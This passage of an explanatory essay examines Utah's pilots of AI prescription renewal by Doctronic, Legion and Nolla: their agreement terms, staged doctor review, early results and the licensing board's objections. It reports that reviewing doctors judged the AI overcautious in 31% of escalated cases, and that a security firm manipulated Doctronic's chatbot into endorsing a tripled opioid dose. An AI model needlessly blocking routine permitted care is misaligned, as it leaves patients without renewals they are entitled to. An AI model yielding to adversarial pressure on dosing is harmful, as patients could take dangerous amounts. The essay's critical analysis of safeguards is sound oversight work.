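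A patient may need the better treatment before the committee meets to review the rule. Her case can go to a clinician as an exception, with the model's evidence attached.

The objection is strongest against limits close to the doses patients normally need, such as 15 mg for Mrs. Gray, where there might often be good grounds for a well-informed model to go higher. It is weak against the block at 30 mg, because a model whose pharmacology was really better than the committee's would hardly ever propose such a dose.

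## Utah's trials of automated prescribing

Utah is testing whether software can prescribe without a doctor approving each order. Since 2024, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to temporarily waive state rules for companies trying out AI products. Doctronic and Legion Health have waivers to renew prescriptions with AI, and Nolla Health has one to issue new prescriptions for acne.

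Utah's first trial was with Doctronic, which signed a contract with the state in October 2025, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still publishes it as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The waiver lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Prescription renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot in January.

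### How a renewal works

Suppose Mrs. Gray lived in Utah and her drug were on Doctronic's list. Under the agreement, a renewal would go through these steps:

1. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside company and photographs her pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks that the name on the label is hers and reads the drug and dose.
3. It looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah clinician takes over.
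4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a doctor.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, so the agreement sets no maximum doses and relies on the original doctor to have chosen a safe dose. This restriction on the AI rules out many of the mistakes that language models make when they work out doses, but repeating a dose can also be a mistake. A dose that suited Mrs. Gray last year may now be too high if her kidneys have weakened. And if 15 mg no longer controls her pain, the AI can't try 20 mg, so she needs a doctor.

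### Fixed terms and the AI's judgement

Some terms of the agreement are hard limits that a simple program could check. Others depend on how well the AI understands the patient.

| Term | What decides whether a request meets it |
| --- | --- |
| The drug is on a list of 192 | Looking it up |
| The drug is not a controlled substance | Looking it up in the legal schedules |
| The drug, dose and treatment stay the same | Comparing the order with the last prescription |
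| The patient has proved her identity | The outside company's check |
| She has not had too many renewals without seeing a clinician | Counting, but the agreement gives no number |
| She has no worrying side effects | The AI's judgement |
| Her medicines do not interact dangerously | The AI's review of all her medicines and supplements |
| The case is not too complex | The AI, using thresholds that the agreement does not give |

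The agreement doesn't specify whether a separate program must enforce the fixed terms or whether an instruction to the AI is enough.

The terms that rely on judgement are harder to enforce. If a woman on a blood pressure drug mentions that she has been tired lately, the AI has to decide whether the drug might be responsible. It uses the same judgement to decide when to escalate, so a case it misjudges as simple may never reach a doctor. As backstops, patients can ask for a doctor at any point, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a doctor, and a second language model reviews every conversation.

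Missing information is a more serious problem. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show her blood tests or a new diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which affects whether she should keep taking it. A doctor may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the database. A critique of the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), argues that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

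### Drugs that need monitoring

The list ranges from vitamin E to drugs with potentially fatal side effects. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients. Apixaban prevents clots and strokes but can cause severe bleeding, especially if the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. Refusing to renew apixaban is also risky, because a patient who runs out loses protection against strokes within days.

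Members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards criticised these choices. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the AI office defended the list partly by saying it excluded drugs "requiring routine laboratory monitoring". Yet the same memorandum proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing apixaban, and that patients starting refills of chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test. Nonalgorithmic names two more drugs on the list that need blood tests, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

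The office's proposals were more convincing than its defence. It proposed removing flecainide altogether. Before each refill of apixaban or two similar drugs, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers that raise the risk, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. The software could never renew a short course of steroids such as prednisone by itself.

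These rules would replace several of the AI's judgements with fixed conditions. The AI would no longer decide whether unusual bruising matters, although it would still depend on the patient to mention it. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports that one drug has been removed from the list but doesn't name it. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now has 190 drugs.

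The original list also includes a headache drug that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital, a barbiturate. The agreement excludes controlled substances but doesn't give this combination's status under federal or Utah law. If either law controls it, the list conflicts with that exclusion, and a program that checked only the list would renew a drug the agreement excludes.

### When doctors stop checking first

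The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press reports describe the first phase differently from the agreement. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic requires doctors to review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic also reports 250 per group of medicines. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, gives the agreement's figure of 250 patients in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). These accounts can both be true if Doctronic follows a stricter rule than the signed agreement requires, since the agreement contains only the 250-patient rule.

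The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so the stricter rule would require 2,250 reviews instead of one review for each renewal by the first 250 patients. One class consists of five drugs that prevent clots, including apixaban. If few of those patients took any of these five drugs, the AI could move on to renewing apixaban after doctors had tested the AI mainly on drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol.

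Even after reaching 250 patients, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the state will let it leave the first phase. Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires it to check all of them. Doctronic's website, meanwhile, advertises its authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop".

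### Results so far

In January, a state spokesperson told reporters that Doctronic's data showed its AI matching doctors' prescription recommendations more than 99% of the time, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The company's proposal to the state cites a similar figure from a study that its founders co-wrote, which covered 500 urgent-care video visits rather than renewals. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of those visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Agreement on urgent care is poor evidence that the AI can tell when a patient should stop a drug they have taken for years.

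Utah reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

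A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all recommended renewals. This measure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second doctor's review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. She did not review the renewals that the first doctor approved, and she would probably have questioned some of them.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewing doctor might not have known that anything was missing. A better test would be to give some patients a full consultation with a doctor who hadn't seen the AI's notes, then compare the two decisions.

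KUER, a Utah public radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and published the results on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of them, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the earlier results. The two figures cover different periods and probably count different things. Many requests may never have reached a decision because the patient gave up, failed an identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

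In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, these cases made up just over 2%. In the first phase, a doctor can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the drug. In the third phase, 1,000 renewals would include about 20 such cases at the same rate, and reviewing a 10% sample would find about two of them, after the prescriptions had gone out.

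Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state is now having 10 volunteer clinicians review the company's figures. The absence of reported harm among so few renewals is weak evidence against rare dangers, or against slow ones such as a patient staying on the wrong drug for a year.

The AI may change after doctors have tested it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Reducing unnecessary escalations would help patients, but it could let through cases that the more cautious version would have caught. Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an AI tool without the scrutiny it first received. The simplest protection would be to repeat at least part of the first phase after a major change.

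### The opioid test

A security firm got Doctronic's public chatbot to endorse tripling a patient's opioid dose. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside report had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". It said that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely and that "hard stops" prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

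The reply is a good answer to the fear that someone could talk the AI into supplying opioids. The public chatbot gives advice, while the renewal service works from a closed list and can't raise a dose. If a separate program enforces those limits, the chatbot's advice about the larger dose makes no difference. But the status page doesn't explain how the limits work or whether anyone has attacked them directly, so the state's assurance is weaker than a published test would be.

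The reply also leaves out the limits that depend on judgement. A model that endorses a dangerous opioid dose under pressure might also accept a patient's false assurance that she has had no bleeding on apixaban, and renew her prescription. No rule about controlled substances would prevent that renewal. Advice can also do harm without a new prescription, since a patient who already has opioids at home could take more.

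### The licensing board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from news reports in January, its chair told the Associated Press. The pilot's own oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

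The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It said patients who keep renewing without one "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said he often finds that patients' medical situations have changed when he sees them after six months.

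The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. The last point fairly answers the claim that patients were already in danger, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once doctors stopped reviewing every renewal.

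The state justifies the trials mainly as a way to improve access to care. In its May memorandum, the AI office cited estimates that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that missed medication is associated with around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas software could renew a prescription in minutes. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor may be better off with an imperfect renewal than with none.

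A renewal service could not prevent all 125,000 deaths, since people also miss doses because they forget, feel better or dislike the side effects. Matt Pavelle, another Doctronic founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including being unable to afford the drug. The pilot has not shown that it reduces missed doses. About three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them later.

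The office also argued that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board's description implies. Doctors often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. This is a strong argument against holding AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. But an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap, while Doctronic can renew repeatedly, and old test results and other records matter most in long-term illness. The office conceded that the comparison was "not a complete defense".

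The memorandum considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record:

- **Hard requirement:** The AI could renew a drug only if it retrieved the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Soft requirement:** Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and a patient who refused both could give a reason and continue.
- **No change:** The pilot would go on without either condition.

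The office recommended the soft requirement because a hard one might exclude people who have no regular doctor. That worry seems exaggerated, since those people could still take the free appointment. The office also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records mattered most, which is hard to reconcile with its proposal to require test results for apixaban. A hard requirement for drugs that need monitoring and a soft one for the rest would fit the evidence better, and the office's rules for individual drugs partly achieve this.

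In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office also proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its later slides list updated terms among the pilot's improvements. Utah's waiver doesn't cover federal law, and Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought FDA permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

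The two sides have since begun to cooperate. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), members at a June meeting discussed forming a working group with the AI office, and one complained that the debate had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". The office's director, Zach Boyd, later told Fierce Healthcare that the group existed. The state has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

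### Legion's psychiatric renewals and Nolla's acne treatments

Legion's pilot covers only psychiatric drugs that people take long term, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Legion's AI cannot start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand a patient over to a human if the patient asks for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

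The department calls these triggers "hard stops", but only the response is fixed, and detecting a trigger can require judgement. A program can recognise a benzodiazepine by its name, whereas to recognise suicidal thoughts the AI may have to interpret a remark such as "I don't see much point lately". If it misses the meaning, the stop never operates. Asking every patient directly about suicide would help, though some would not answer truthfully.

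Nolla's pilot goes further by issuing first prescriptions, but for much milder drugs. Adults in Utah can get creams and other topical treatments for acne through an app, without an office visit. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can select only from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured medical information.

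All three pilots loosen medical review in stages:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

Doctors must also agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time in the first stage, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and more than 99% in the second, which allows at most nine in 1,000. Doctronic's agreement requires it to measure how often doctors agree with its AI but sets no minimum. Doctronic's rate over the first five months was 91%, or 97% counting a second doctor's approval. Both would have fallen short of Legion's minimums if the state calculated agreement in the same way.

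Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. A lower pass mark may be reasonable for acne, because most mistakes with a cream do less harm than mistakes with a blood thinner. The closed list limits how dangerous the treatment can be, but it can't ensure that the patient has acne. Someone with a different skin disease could get a permitted cream that does nothing for it and then wait weeks before seeing a doctor.
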